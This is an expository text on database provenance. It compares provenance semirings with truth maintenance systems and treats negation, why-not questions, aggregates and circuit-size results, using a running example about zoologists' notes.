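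A long list of witnesses is of little use to a reader if each differs from the last by only a fact or two. In *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries*, Calautti, Milani and Pieris (2026) look for a small set of witnesses that differ from each other as much as possible. They measure the distance between two witnesses by counting the source facts that appear in only one of them, and they maximize the total distance over all pairs. The witnesses {p, r} and {q, t} for "cat, gray" are at distance 4, while {p, r} and {p, s}, which both rely on Sue's note about mice, are at distance 2.

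Finding the best selection of a given size is NP-hard even for some queries with a single rule. Recursion doesn't cause this hardness, because a recursive rule needs a second rule to get started. In experiments, exact methods were practical for up to three witnesses. A faster method guarantees at least half the best possible total distance, and it usually came close to the best total and took well under a second.

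## Truth maintenance labels compared with provenance

Almost thirty years before Green and colleagues published their algebra, artificial intelligence researchers already had truth maintenance systems (TMSs), programs that record the justifications for a reasoner's beliefs and update the beliefs when assumptions change. Mathematically, provenance semirings can be described as a successor to one kind of TMS, but there is little evidence that they grew out of truth maintenance research.

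*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) divides a reasoning program into a problem solver and a truth maintenance system (TMS). The problem solver holds the subject knowledge and draws the inferences. For example, it might match Sue's note that cats eat mice with Val's note that mice are gray, and conclude "cat, gray". It then passes the inference to the TMS, which treats all three statements as symbols without internal structure and works out which symbols follow from which.

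### Doyle's system and its single set of beliefs

Jon Doyle described the first truth maintenance module in his 1978 MIT master's thesis and in a journal article the next year. McAllester (1990) writes in *Truth Maintenance* that the idea of an independent module was more influential than any particular mechanism inside it.

In Doyle's system, each statement is a node that is either IN (believed) or OUT (not believed). OUT means that the system lacks a reason to believe the statement, which is different from believing its opposite. A justification has an IN list, an OUT list and a conclusion. It is valid when every node on its IN list is IN and every node on its OUT list is OUT. A node is IN if it has a valid justification that doesn't depend, directly or indirectly, on the node itself.

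The OUT list lets the system accept something by default. Suppose Zack accepts Val's notes about mice unless there is reason to think that the light was bad:

| IN list | OUT list | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| none | bad light | mouse, gray |
| none | bad light | mouse, red |
| cat, mouse; mouse, gray | none | cat, gray |
| cat, rat; rat, gray | none | cat, gray |
| cat, mouse; mouse, red | none | cat, red |

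The other three notes are premises, with both lists empty. At first "bad light" is OUT and everything else is IN. The system selects one valid justification, say the one about mice, as the current support of "cat, gray".

When Val reports that the light was bad, the system has to revise its labels. *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective* (Beck, 2017) sets out the procedure, which Doyle had described only informally. The system collects all nodes whose current support depends on the changed node, marks them as undecided, and looks for valid justifications again. Both mouse notes and "cat, red" go OUT, while "cat, gray" comes back IN through the rats. Setting r and s to 0 in the polynomials gave the same result.

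Doyle's system handles contradictions with an extra procedure called *dependency-directed backtracking*. Suppose the area has only one species of rat, which is either gray and too large for a cat to eat, or brown and small enough. Sue's note that cats eat rats then contradicts Val's note that rats are gray. The system traces the contradiction to the defaults behind it, picks one as the culprit, and adds a justification for something on the culprit's OUT list.

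For example, if Zack had accepted each rat note unless its author had made a mistake, the system might add a justification for "Sue made a mistake" that rests on Val's note. Sue's note then goes OUT and the contradiction disappears. But nobody reported that mistake, and the system added its justification to remove the contradiction. Beck points out that, after such additions, the system can settle on beliefs that the original justifications wouldn't allow. An auditor would have to distinguish the added justifications from the original ones.

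### Assumptions, environments and labels

De Kleer objected that Doyle's design could hold only one set of beliefs at a time. He had been writing programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that each component works, predicts what the circuit should do, and compares the predictions with measurements. Because some component is broken, the predictions eventually conflict, and each conflict narrows down which component could be at fault. The program therefore needs to keep contradictory predictions at the same time and record which assumptions each one depends on.

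In de Kleer's *assumption-based* truth maintenance system (ATMS), an assumption is the decision to accept something, as distinct from the thing accepted. Provenance likewise separates a token from its source fact. An *environment* is a set of assumptions, and a node holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions and the recorded justifications. A *nogood* is an environment from which a contradiction follows. A node's *label* is a collection of environments in which it holds.

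Let p, q, r, s and t be the decisions to accept the five notes. The label of "cat, gray" consists of the environments {p, r} and {q, t}, and the label of "cat, red" consists of {p, s}. To check whether "cat, gray" holds for someone who accepts only p, s and t, the system checks whether that set contains either environment in the label. It contains neither, so the answer is no. The system can then answer a question about a different set of assumptions without changing the status of any conclusion.

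De Kleer requires a label to have four properties. The last column shows a label of "cat, gray" that lacks each one:

| Property | Requirement | Faulty label |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | no environment in the label is contradictory | {p, r}, {q, t}, once {q, t} is a nogood |
| Sound | the node follows from every environment in the label | {p, r}, {q, t}, {p, t} |
| Complete | every consistent environment from which the node follows contains one in the label | {p, r} alone, when {q, t} is not a nogood |
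| Minimal | no environment in the label contains another | {p, r}, {p, r, s}, {q, t} |

Together, these properties allow only one label for a node, the set of all minimal consistent environments from which the node follows. By completeness, each of these minimal environments contains an environment in the label. By soundness, the node follows from that one too, so the two must be the same. Conversely, if the node followed from a proper subset of an environment in the label, then by completeness that subset would contain another environment in the label, which minimality forbids. The final labels therefore don't depend on the order in which the problem solver reports its inferences.

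### How the system updates a label

De Kleer's worked example uses five assumptions, A to E. The statement x + y = 1 has the label {A, B}, {B, C, D}, and x = 1 has the label {A, C}, {D, E}. The set {A, B, E} is a nogood. The problem solver infers y = 0 from the two equations.

Since y = 0 needs both equations, the system takes one environment from each label and forms their union, in every possible way:

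| | {A, C} | {D, E} |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | {A, B, C} | {A, B, D, E} |
| {B, C, D} | {A, B, C, D} | {B, C, D, E} |

The truth maintenance system deletes {A, B, C, D} because it contains {A, B, C}, and {A, B, D, E} because it contains the nogood. This leaves {A, B, C} and {B, C, D, E} as the label of y = 0.

A change to one label may affect others further along. Wotawa, in *ATMS*, a set of lecture slides, gives an algorithm that passes on only what is new:

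1. When a justification arrives, form the unions of environments from its antecedents' labels, deleting nogoods and supersets along the way.
2. Compare the results with the conclusion's existing label. Discard each new environment that contains an old one, delete each old environment that contains a new one, and add the new ones that remain.
3. If the conclusion is the special node for a contradiction, record the new environments as nogoods and remove them and their supersets from every label.
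4. Otherwise, send the added environments to each justification that uses this node, and start again from step 1.

The process ends because a finite number of assumptions has only finitely many environments.

Wotawa applies it to a coffee machine that produces no coffee. The three assumptions are that the machine has water, that it has beans and that somebody pressed the start button. Together they imply coffee, so {Water, Beans, Request} becomes a nogood. When somebody reports that there is definitely water, the nogood shrinks to {Beans, Request}, so either the beans are missing or nobody pressed the button. In polynomial terms, this sets the Water token in a product to 1.

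### Deriving the match

Each node has an equation. If "cat, gray" has one justification from p and r and another from q and t, its equation is

"cat, gray" = p · r + q · t

where multiplication joins the antecedents of a justification and addition joins alternative justifications. Green and colleagues write one such equation for each derived fact. To compute labels from the equations, we need to know which operations an ATMS uses for + and ·.

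When a conclusion has alternative justifications, de Kleer takes the union of the collections of environments that they yield. When a justification has several antecedents, he takes every combination of one environment from each antecedent's label and forms the union of the environments in each combination. After each operation, the system can drop any environment that contains another. These are the operations of PosBool(X), the semiring of minimal witnesses, so apart from nogoods, a label in an ATMS is a provenance record in PosBool(X).

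We can check this by multiplying out de Kleer's example as ordinary polynomials:

(AB + BCD) · (AC + DE) = A²BC + ABDE + ABC²D + BCD²E

Dropping the exponents gives ABC + ABDE + ABCD + BCDE. Absorption removes ABCD because it contains ABC. Setting ABE to 0 also removes ABDE, leaving ABC + BCDE, the label de Kleer computed.

| Truth maintenance | Provenance |
|---|---|
| assumption | token |
| justification without an OUT list | one application of a rule |
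| environment in a label | minimal witness |
| label | element of PosBool(X) |
| premise, whose label is the empty environment | 1 |
| node with an empty label | 0 |
| nogood | product set to 0 |

The last row extends the algebra slightly. When Zack learns that the two rat notes conflict, {q, t} becomes a nogood, and the label of "cat, gray" shrinks from {p, r}, {q, t} to {p, r}. In the polynomial pr + qt, this sets the *product* qt to 0 but leaves q and t unchanged, so Sue's rat note still supports "cat, rat" and Val's still supports "rat, gray". Retracting either note would also have removed qt, but it would have removed a conclusion that may well be true.

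Deleting contradictory terms at every step gives the same result as deleting them at the end. A contradictory environment can absorb only environments that contain it, which are contradictory too, and taking unions never makes it consistent. Deletion is therefore a homomorphism from PosBool(X) to a smaller semiring with the extra law qt = 0. The nogoods come from the same kind of provenance, since they are the minimal witnesses of the contradiction. If the empty environment is contradictory, then 1 = 0 and every label is empty. De Kleer recommends reporting this to the user as an error.

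Labels can also be described in terms of logic. *Argument Calculus and Networks* builds on definitions that Reiter and de Kleer gave in 1987, and shows that a label lists the *prime implicants* of the condition for a statement. A prime implicant is a conjunction that guarantees the statement but stops guaranteeing it if we drop any part. For "(p and r) or (q and t)", the prime implicants are "p and r" and "q and t". When a condition has no negation, its prime implicants are its minimal witnesses, so under this description too, the label lists the minimal witnesses.

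Absorption also removes loops from labels, as it does from provenance. If a justifies b and b justifies a, with no other support, both labels stay empty. If a then gets an environment from elsewhere, the system passes it to b and back to a, then stops because a already has it.

### Evaluating the equations or solving them

Without OUT lists, Doyle's system and de Kleer's can hold the same equations. Doyle's evaluates them for one set of assumptions, using only the values true and false, while de Kleer's solves them symbolically, which gives the answers for all sets of assumptions at once.

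McAllester similarly says that a system of the first kind receives a set of premises, marks them as true and propagates their consequences, while an ATMS performs "universal propagation", independently of any particular premises. Both systems give the same answer when asked whether a statement follows from given premises. For justifications without negation, this is a case of the factorization theorem, because testing whether the premises contain an environment in the statement's label amounts to substituting true for the accepted tokens and false for the rest.

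McAllester asks why anyone would choose the second method, which can take exponential time and space where the first takes linear time. One reason is that looking up an answer is quicker than recomputing it, if the labels stay small. The other is that fault diagnosis needs the minimal sets to find the smallest number of faults that explain what the device did. An overseer who wants to know which sources a conclusion depends on also needs these sets.

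### What truth maintenance adds

OUT lists don't fit the semiring algebra. Suppose Zack accepts Sue's rat note unless Val's is IN, and Val's unless Sue's is IN. Then there are two acceptable sets of beliefs, one with each note, and the justifications give no reason to prefer either. A statement whose only justification is that it is itself OUT has no acceptable status. Equations built from addition and multiplication over truth values always have a single least solution, because extra support never removes a conclusion. With OUT lists it can, so provenance needs something beyond the semiring operations to handle negation.

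Beck explains that, in such cases, the acceptable sets of beliefs in Doyle's system are the *answer sets* of a logic program with negation. Charles Elkan proved this correspondence in 1990, but it fails when a statement depends on its own absence. Deciding whether a network of justifications has any acceptable set is NP-complete. Doyle's procedure can also run forever or accept a statement supported only by itself.

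A TMS also influences which inferences the problem solver draws next, because its nogoods mark combinations of assumptions that are not worth exploring. A provenance record, as Green and colleagues define it, only describes the result of a given query and does not represent contradictions.

A TMS also expects its input to keep changing. A stored polynomial has no token for a new note, so Zack has to run the rule again. In an ATMS, the problem solver must draw the new inference too, but the system then revises every label that depends on it. Permanent retractions are less convenient. The problem solver can withdraw r by making {r} a nogood, which has the effect of setting r to 0. If r later turns out to be right after all, however, undoing the nogood may affect every label in the system. With a stored polynomial, we only have to give r its old value back. (For a temporary doubt, an ATMS user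 can simply ask about an environment that leaves r out.)

De Kleer makes a *justification* retractable by adding an assumption to it that stands for the inference itself. This is the same device as giving Zack's two rules for hunting animals their own tokens.

### What provenance adds

An ATMS label leaves out the same information as PosBool(X), such as copy counts and redundant derivations. But each ATMS node also stores its justifications, which amount to the provenance equations. If the system records every inference separately, solving these equations again in a richer semiring would recover this information.

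Truth maintenance researchers attached numbers to labels. Wotawa describes a *possibilistic* ATMS, in which each justification has a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. A chain of inferences is only as certain as its least certain step, which is the minimum rule of the fuzzy logic semiring. The environments in a label also have degrees, and a larger environment may stay alongside a smaller one if it makes the conclusion more certain. This is a sensible exception to absorption, and pricing requires a similar one. The semiring approach contributes a general test for such schemes. Any two operations that obey the semiring laws will work, and one theorem covers them all.

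Green and colleagues could also ask whether two queries have the same provenance on every database, because they knew the queries. An ATMS has only the inferences that the problem solver has reported so far. A "complete" label is complete with respect to those inferences, and may still lack an environment because the problem solver never made the inferences that lead to it. This isn't a concern for Zack's table, since a database runs the rule on every combination of notes. But if a reasoner explores only part of what it could infer, a record with no alternative derivation is weak evidence that none exists.

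### Descent or rediscovery

The 2007 paper contains no evidence that provenance semirings derive from truth maintenance. None of the 33 entries in its bibliography is by Doyle or de Kleer or about a TMS. The related work that Green and colleagues discuss comes from databases, formal languages (where Chomsky and Schützenberger had used power series to count the ways of parsing a sentence) and constraint satisfaction.

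Bistarelli, Montanari and Rossi had been using semirings since the 1990s in constraint satisfaction, a branch of artificial intelligence. Their constraints are the same as K-relations, though their semirings exclude copy counts and provenance polynomials. Green and colleagues, who learned of this work from a colleague and an anonymous referee, remark that database researchers and constraint researchers "sadly tend to ignore each other", and give the original version of their own paper as an example.

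Truth maintenance research also neglected database research. The conditional tables of Imieliński and Lipski appeared in 1984, two years before the ATMS, and combine conditions by the same Boolean algebra. De Kleer doesn't cite them, and traces the ATMS to earlier TMSs and to programs for analyzing circuits. Researchers in other fields also developed related ideas. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) compares provenance semirings with the "derivation semirings" that Goodman introduced in 1998 to record how a program derived an item. Within truth maintenance, Fehrer described Doyle's and de Kleer's systems in a single logic of labelled formulas in 1996, eleven years before the semiring paper.

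"Rediscovery" is therefore the better word. The match can be explained without any contact between the fields, because anyone who records joint and alternative support, and treats logically equivalent records as equal, will end up with the algebra of "and" and "or". Ideas may still have passed between the fields in conversation, since a missing citation doesn't rule that out.

Some researchers have since deliberately combined the two traditions. In *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (2020), Friedman, Rye and colleagues turn each activity logged in the W3C's PROV format into a TMS justification, then compute environments that include the software operations as well as the data sources. They cite de Kleer and a database paper on lineage, but no work on provenance semirings.

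Their example is a fictional intelligence report that the cargo ship *Lady Ada* was in the United States. The conclusion has three derivations. One uses the ship's own position signal. The other two use a news article and a social media post, and both need a program that recognizes names in text. When an analyst switches off self-reported data, the two texts still support the conclusion. When the analyst also switches off name recognition, the conclusion has no support left. If a stands for the signal, n for name recognition, and b and c for the texts, we can summarize the record as a + nb + nc. The analyst's two changes set a and n to 0.

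The conclusion therefore has three derivations but a resilience of only 2, and even that figure depends on the quality of the logs. Friedman and colleagues assume that every program records its activity correctly, completely and at the right level of detail. They warn that otherwise the results may mislead the analyst and so be worse than useless. They would admit to the system only programs whose logging meets that standard.

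## Negation, missing facts and totals

Some conclusions depend on what is missing from the data. Suppose Zack lists the prey that Val has not noted as red:

NotRed(y) :- Sue(x, y), not Val(y, red)

From the original five notes, Zack gets "rat" but not "mouse", because s is a note that mice are red. Val would remove "rat" from the table by adding a note about red rats, and would add "mouse" by withdrawing s.

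Neither change could happen with the earlier rules, where more input could only add derivations. Provenance polynomials have the same limitation. If each token is either true or false, changing one from false to true can make a polynomial true but never false, because its only operations are "and" and "or". No polynomial in p and s can therefore represent the entry "mouse", which should be true when p is true and s is false, and false when both are true.

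### Subtracting annotations

Zack's rule subtracts one table from another: the prey in Sue's notebook minus the animals Val noted as red. An obvious remedy is to add subtraction to the semiring. For counts, five copies minus three leaves two, and three minus five leaves none. In 2010 Geerts and Poggi applied a general version of this truncated subtraction, called the *monus*, to annotated tables.

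*On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) defines a ⊖ b as the smallest c for which a ≤ b + c. Here a ≤ b means that adding some element to a gives b, the same order used for recursive rules. For truth values, a ⊖ b means "a and not b". For confidence scores, where addition takes the maximum, a ⊖ b equals a if a > b, and 0 otherwise.

They then match identities for queries with laws for annotations, as Green and colleagues did for the other operations:

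| Identity for queries | Law for annotations |
|---|---|
| R − R is empty | a ⊖ a = 0 |
| An empty table minus R is empty | 0 ⊖ a = 0 |
| R ∪ (S − R) = S ∪ (R − S) | a + (b ⊖ a) = b + (a ⊖ b) |
| R − (S ∪ T) = (R − S) − T | a ⊖ (b + c) = (a ⊖ b) ⊖ c |
| Join distributes over difference | a · (b ⊖ c) = a · b ⊖ a · c |

All five identities hold for ordinary tables and for tables with duplicates. The monus is the only subtraction that satisfies the first four. It fails the fifth in several useful semirings, so no definition of difference can satisfy all five in those semirings.

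Clearance levels are one such case. Suppose the same row is secret in table S but top secret in tables R and T. Secret counts as larger than top secret because it is less restrictive, so the row is secret in S − T. Joining that result with R makes the row top secret. If the system joins first, the row is top secret on both sides and the difference is 0, so the optimizer's choice of form determines whether the row appears in the result.

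Amsterdamer and colleagues fix this case by annotating each row with the set of clearance levels that may see it, and subtracting those sets. The row is then in S − T only for readers with exactly secret clearance. Readers with top secret clearance see it in both tables, so for them the difference is empty, and in general readers with a higher clearance can get fewer rows when a query uses subtraction.

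Their list of semirings that satisfy the last law wrongly includes N[X] and why-provenance. Sen, Karmakar and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus*, give counterexamples and check them in Lean. In N[X], the monus subtracts coefficients term by term and replaces negative results with 0. So (x + 1) · (x ⊖ 1) is x² + x, while (x + 1) · x ⊖ (x + 1) · 1 is x².

Subtraction causes a worse problem in N[X], where we can no longer compute a polynomial once and evaluate it later. The difference for "mouse" is p ⊖ s, which equals p because the polynomial s contains no p to subtract. "Mouse" therefore stays in the table, and its record omits s. Substituting one copy for each token gives 1, whereas subtracting the copy counts directly gives 1 ⊖ 1 = 0. Geerts and Poggi proposed a larger algebra in which p ⊖ s stays as an unevaluated expression. Boolean conditions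 also avoid the problem, since they can record "p and not s".

None of this shows that the conclusion "rat" relies on a missing note. An absent note has the annotation 0, so the record of "rat" is q ⊖ 0, which equals q in every semiring with a monus. Grädel and Tannen (2024), in *Provenance Analysis and Semiring Semantics for First-Order Logic*, criticize earlier treatments of difference for not tracking absent information. They also object to using 1 ⊖ a as a general negation. Under the rule for confidence scores, the negation of a claim with confidence 0.9 would get 1 ⊖ 0.9, which is 1.

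### Paired tokens for presence and absence

Grädel and Tannen instead use two tokens for each fact they track, one for its presence and one for its absence. Let u stand for the presence of a note that rats are red, and ū for its absence. The law u · ū = 0 removes any derivation that relies on both. Otherwise the tokens behave as in ordinary polynomials.

One approach to negation first rewrites the formula until "not" applies only to single facts. "Not both A and B" becomes "not A, or not B", and "not every animal sleeps" becomes "some animal does not sleep". It then computes the record by adding for "or" and "some" and multiplying for "and" and "every". This covers all of first-order logic over a finite collection of objects.

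Take the statement that cats eat something Val has not noted as red. If mice and rats are the only candidates, its record is

ps̄ + qū

The opposite statement is that Val has noted everything cats eat as red. For each animal, either Sue has no note of cats eating it or Val does have a note that it is red, which gives

(p̄ + s)(q̄ + u)

Multiplying the two records gives 0, since every term contains some token together with its partner. The two statements can't both be true.

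In the actual notebooks, p, q and s are present and u is absent, so p̄, q̄, s̄ and u are all 0. The first statement's record becomes qū and the second's becomes 0. Unlike the monus record, qū shows that the statement depends on a note being absent, and Zack can give that absence its own confidence. If q has a confidence of 0.9 and ū has 0.7, the first statement gets their product, 0.63. The monus record q would give 0.9, as if the absence were certain.

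(An absence token represents the lack of a *record*. Perhaps Val never looked at a rat in daylight. Zack needs some reason to think the notebook is complete before giving ū a high value.)

Keeping the full expression ps̄ + qū also helps when the data changes. If Val withdraws s, then s̄ is no longer 0 and the record of the first statement becomes ps̄ + qū. A system that had kept only qū would miss the new derivation. The method can also handle additions, provided that someone anticipated them. For example, Zack can store "cat, red" as ps + qu and leave u at 0 until Val writes the note.

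One drawback is that the record of "not A" can't be calculated from the record of A alone, because it also depends on how A is worded. For example, "A or A" has the same lowest price as A, but its negation, "not A and not A", costs twice as much as "not A". Grädel and Tannen know that some people see this as a problem, but they consider it a feature.

### Why a fact is missing

People often want to know why a result is missing, but a record of 0 doesn't explain this. Grädel and Tannen answer such *why-not* questions by computing the record of the negation. For example, the statement that Val has noted everything cats eat as red is false, and its negation has the record qū, meaning that cats eat rats and no note says that rats are red.

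The same record shows that making the statement true requires reducing qū to 0, either by removing Sue's rat note or by adding Val's missing one. Zack can't determine from the record which of these changes would be honest.

In one example, a network of three points should contain a point with arrows to both of the others and none coming back, but has none. The record gives four minimal explanations for this. There are two minimal repairs, each of which adds one arrow and deletes another. With assumed prices for adding, deleting and using facts, one repair costs 45 and the other 50.

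Why-not answers can be very long. "Cat, purple" is missing from Zack's first table because, for every animal, either Sue has no note that cats eat it or Val has no note that it is purple. Sue has notes that cats eat mice and rats, so for those two the missing note must be Val's. For an elephant, both notes are missing, and either absence is a sufficient reason. With 20 animals like the elephant, multiplying out the record gives 2²⁰ terms, or more than a million explanations, each listing 22 absences. The unexpanded record contains only 42 absences.

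Grädel and Tannen prove that, for a fixed formula, the size of the unexpanded expression is polynomial in the size of the data, but the expression can grow exponentially when multiplied out if the formula contains "every". Negating an ordinary query turns "some" into "every", so a why-not question can have a very large answer even when the query has short records. The number of minimal repairs can also be exponential.

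It helps to track only the absences that someone wants explained. The others can have the annotation 1. If Zack does this for everything cats obviously don't eat, absorption leaves one explanation, that Val has no note of purple mice or purple rats.

### Missing paths and recursive rules

It is harder to explain why a food chain is absent than why one is present, because one finite tree shows that a chain exists, but showing that none exists means ruling out chains of every length. In terms of equations, the existence of chains corresponds to the least solution and their absence to a greatest solution.

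Dannert, Grädel and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Absorptive Polynomials and Provenance Semantics for Fixed-Point Logic*, extend paired tokens to fixed-point logic. Power series are enough when a formula uses only least solutions and negates only source facts. For greatest solutions, they require absorption, which guarantees that multiplying a value by another element never makes it larger. They also require well-behaved limits for both rising and falling sequences. Their records can have infinite exponents, which represent arguments that use a fact infinitely often.

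*Why(-Not)-Provenance for Datalog with Negation* (Bogaerts, Calautti and colleagues) uses graphs instead. Its example is a network with arrows from a to b, a to c, b to c, c to d, and d to e. The chain rules derive a path from a to e, and the question is why there is no path from e to a.

A *justification graph* extends a derivation tree by allowing absences as nodes and by allowing cycles. To justify an absence, one picks a failed condition in every rule application that could have produced the fact. For example, a path from e to a could be a direct arrow or two paths that meet at one of the five points. The direct arrow is missing. The route through b fails because there is no path from e to b, and the route through d fails because there is no path from d to a. These missing paths need justifications too, and the process continues until every branch ends at a missing arrow or returns to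 an absence already in the graph.

The finished graph depends on the absence of six arrows, those from d and e to a, b and c. These missing arrows form a cut, so no path leads from {d, e} to {a, b, c}. The arrow from c to d does not change this because it points the other way.

Circular support is allowed for absences but not for facts. For example, if each of several paths could exist only by way of another, none of them exists. A branch that continues forever therefore counts as true if it runs through absences and false if it runs through facts.

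Some branches alternate between facts and absences forever, and the two standard semantics treat these differently. The *well-founded* semantics gives one interpretation of the data, in which a fact may be true, false or unknown. The *stable model* semantics allows several interpretations, or none, and every fact is either true or false in each. (Stable models are the answer sets that correspond to acceptable beliefs under OUT lists.)

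Zack accepts Sue's rat note unless he accepts Val's, and accepts Val's unless he accepts Sue's. The well-founded semantics leaves both unknown, while each of the two stable models accepts one of them. In the model that accepts Sue's note, the record of that acceptance consists of her note and the fact that Val's is not accepted. Val's is not accepted because Sue's is, so an auditor who traces that absence returns to the acceptance they were trying to explain.

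Bogaerts and colleagues also consider the conclusion that one can get from a to e but not back. One witness consists of the four arrows of the route through b, c and d, plus the six missing arrows. Another consists of the three arrows of the shorter route, plus the four missing arrows from e to the other points. Each witness guarantees the conclusion in any database that agrees with it and contains the same points. The points must be the same because a new point f, with arrows from e to f and from f to a, would create a way back without adding any of the arrows listed as missing.

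Recognizing such a witness is NP-complete under both semantics, as it is for rules without negation. The same holds for witnesses that answer why-not questions. Bogaerts and colleagues prove that negation makes the problem no harder by showing that any justification, even one that unrolls into an infinite tree, can be reduced to polynomial size without changing its witness. For each fact or absence in the witness, they keep one shortened path from the root, then merge repeated parts elsewhere. For stable models, they also turn infinite alternating branches into finite loops.

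### Totals and counts

Suppose Sue also writes down how many meals each note covers, 20 for the mice and 10 for the rats. Zack reports a total of 30. If p turns out to be wrong, the total should become 10.

Annotations on whole rows can't handle this compactly. A row with "total: 10" is correct if q is present and p is absent, but wrong if both are present, so it involves a hidden negation, as "mouse" did. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) use this argument in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* to prove that semiring annotations on rows can't handle sums or maxima and still allow later substitution. Adding negated tokens would allow one row for each possible total, but n notes can have 2ⁿ different totals.

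They put the tokens inside the value instead. Zack's table has a single total,

p ⊗ 20 + q ⊗ 10

where ⊗ attaches a token to a number. Setting p to 0 and q to 1 gives 10, and two copies of the mouse note with one of the rat note give 50. The expression has one term per note, so it grows only in proportion to the data. For a maximum, the terms are the same and "max" replaces the plus sign. When a query computes a total for each group, the row also gets the annotation δ(p + q), where δ turns 0 into 0 and any positive count into 1. The row then appears once if the group has any members.

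Sums need a record that keeps counts. By the laws for ⊗, p ⊗ 40 equals p ⊗ 20 + p ⊗ 20, which equals (p + p) ⊗ 20. In a semiring where p + p = p, this is p ⊗ 20, so 40 meals would be the same as 20. Maxima don't have this problem, because the maximum of 20 and 20 is 20.

Comparing a total with a number is also difficult. If Zack asks for animals with at least 25 recorded meals, the condition p ⊗ 20 + q ⊗ 10 ≥ 25 is neither true nor false until p and q have values. Amsterdamer and colleagues treat the whole comparison as a new token. In SQL, such conditions go in the HAVING clause. Until 2026, ProvSQL could display these comparison tokens but not evaluate them.

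Sen and colleagues now give them a value in every commutative semiring with a monus. Their method treats each nonempty subset of a group's rows as a possible state of the data. For each subset that meets the condition, it multiplies together the annotations of the rows in the subset, then multiplies the result by 1 ⊖ the sum of the other rows' annotations. It then adds up the results for these subsets. When the annotations are Boolean conditions, "at least 25 meals" becomes "p and q", while "at most 15" becomes "q and not p". The method also works for averages, which the earlier construction did not cover directly.

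A query can also count without an aggregate by joining a table with itself k times to find k different rows. The new records agree with those of this older method if the semiring is absorptive and its multiplication distributes over the monus, as with Boolean conditions. Otherwise the two can differ. For at least one fixed query, deciding whether the record is nonzero is NP-complete, but minima, maxima and counts with a small fixed threshold have efficient algorithms in suitable semirings.

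Sen and colleagues tested the method in ProvSQL on 239,377 images in which a vision program had detected 1,570,565 objects. The queries asked for images with at least k refrigerators, or at most k, for k from 0 to 15. Computing the symbolic records took between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds throughout. The self-join was faster for small k, but its cost grew quickly:

| Query | Self-join faster up to | Self-join time relative to the new method, k = 11 | k = 15 |
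|---|---|---|---|
| At least k | k = 4 | 14 times | 106 times |
| At most k | about k = 2 | 7 times | 108 times |

Much of that time went into planning the joins, which took 20 seconds for "at least 15" and 62 seconds for "at most 15". With probabilities included, the new method still took at most half a second. However, no image had more than 13 refrigerators, so a group had at most 8,192 subsets. The test provides little evidence about how the method performs on groups with hundreds of members.

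### What an auditor misses without the absences

Suppose Zack accepts all of Val's notes unless somebody reports bad light, and let b̄ stand for the lack of such a report. The full record of "cat, gray" is then b̄(pr + qt). A single report of bad light would leave "cat, gray" without support, because both derivations depend on there being no such report. A system that records only positive support stores pr + qt, from which an auditor would wrongly conclude that no single error could remove all support.

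The simple test for witnesses, which runs the rules on the witness alone, also stops working. Running the NotRed rule on p alone derives "mouse", but that conclusion is false because the full notebooks contain s. The checker therefore also has to confirm that certain notes are absent, which requires checking the whole notebook, not just the one row needed to confirm that a note is present.

A positive record also doesn't reveal tampering by deletion. If somebody removes s from Val's notebook, "mouse" enters Zack's table with the record p, which is a genuine note by Sue. An auditor could check p carefully and find nothing wrong. With the record ps̄, the auditor would know to check Val's notebook for the missing note s.

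## Computing and storing provenance at scale

Multiplying out the record for the missing entry "cat, purple" made it enormous. Records of facts that are present can grow in the same way. Suppose Val also starts noting what animals eat, and both zoologists record every link in a food chain of 21 animals. Each of the 20 links then has two tokens, x for Sue's note and y for Val's, and the record for the whole chain is

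(x₁ + y₁) · (x₂ + y₂) · … · (x₂₀ + y₂₀)

Computing the factored expression takes 20 additions and 19 multiplications. Expanded into a provenance polynomial, it has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) terms, because each term includes one of the two zoologists for every link.

### Circuits and formulas

Leaving the product unexpanded solves the problem for one conclusion. But the linear version of Zack's chain rules, which adds one link at a time, also derives all the shorter chains, so it produces records for 210 pairs of animals. Writing out a separate product for each pair takes 2,870 additions and multiplications. Most of these are repeats, since the record for animals 1 to 10 is the first sum multiplied by the record for animals 2 to 10. If Zack stores each result once and refers back to it, he needs only 20 additions and 190 multiplications for all 210 pairs.

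A record stored like this is a *circuit*. Its inputs are tokens, and each of its other nodes, called gates, adds or multiplies two earlier results. A *formula* is a circuit in which no gate feeds more than one other gate, so it must repeat any part that it uses twice. To substitute values for the tokens, a program computes each gate once, starting from the inputs. The time this takes depends on the size of the circuit, however many terms the polynomial would have. (Exact probabilities are an exception, since derivations may share sources.)

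Sharing also reduces the record for the earlier 30-layer network, with its billion routes, to 177 gates. For each point, we multiply the token of each incoming arrow by the record of the point where that arrow starts, then add the results.

Deutch, Milo, Roy and Tannen proved in 2014 that for any Datalog program without negation and any absorptive semiring, each derived fact has a circuit whose size is polynomial in the size of the data. One can build the circuit in layers, where each layer applies all the rules once to the results of the layer below. If the rules can derive at most n facts, n + 1 layers are enough, because absorption removes the derivation trees with longer branches.

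Polynomial size can still be too large. Ramusat, Maniu and Senellart (2021), in *A Practical Dynamic Programming Approach to Datalog Provenance Computation*, note that for a network of arrows this construction grows at least with the square of the number of points, so a million points would need roughly a trillion gates. They ruled it out for the networks in their experiments.

Formulas can sometimes be compact too. In *Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings*, Fan, Koutris and Roy (2025) show that non-recursive rules have polynomial-size formulas in any semiring. Their clearest result for recursive rules concerns programs that join two-column tables end to end, as the chain rules do. In an absorptive semiring, such a program has polynomial-size formulas if and only if there is a fixed limit on the length of the chains it accepts.

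Food chains can have any length, so on some data the formulas for Zack's chain rules must grow faster than any polynomial. A circuit for one pair of animals needs only about mn gates, where m is the number of source facts and n is the number of animals. An overseer may therefore have a compact circuit that can be queried quickly, even when the equivalent formula is too long to write out as a single expression.

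The proof uses *depth*, the number of gates on the longest path through a circuit. Unrolling a circuit of depth d gives a formula of size at most 2ᵈ, so a depth proportional to log m is enough for a polynomial-size formula. When the accepted chains follow a regular pattern (one that a simple automaton can check), Fan and colleagues prove that the smallest possible depth is proportional to either log m or (log m)².

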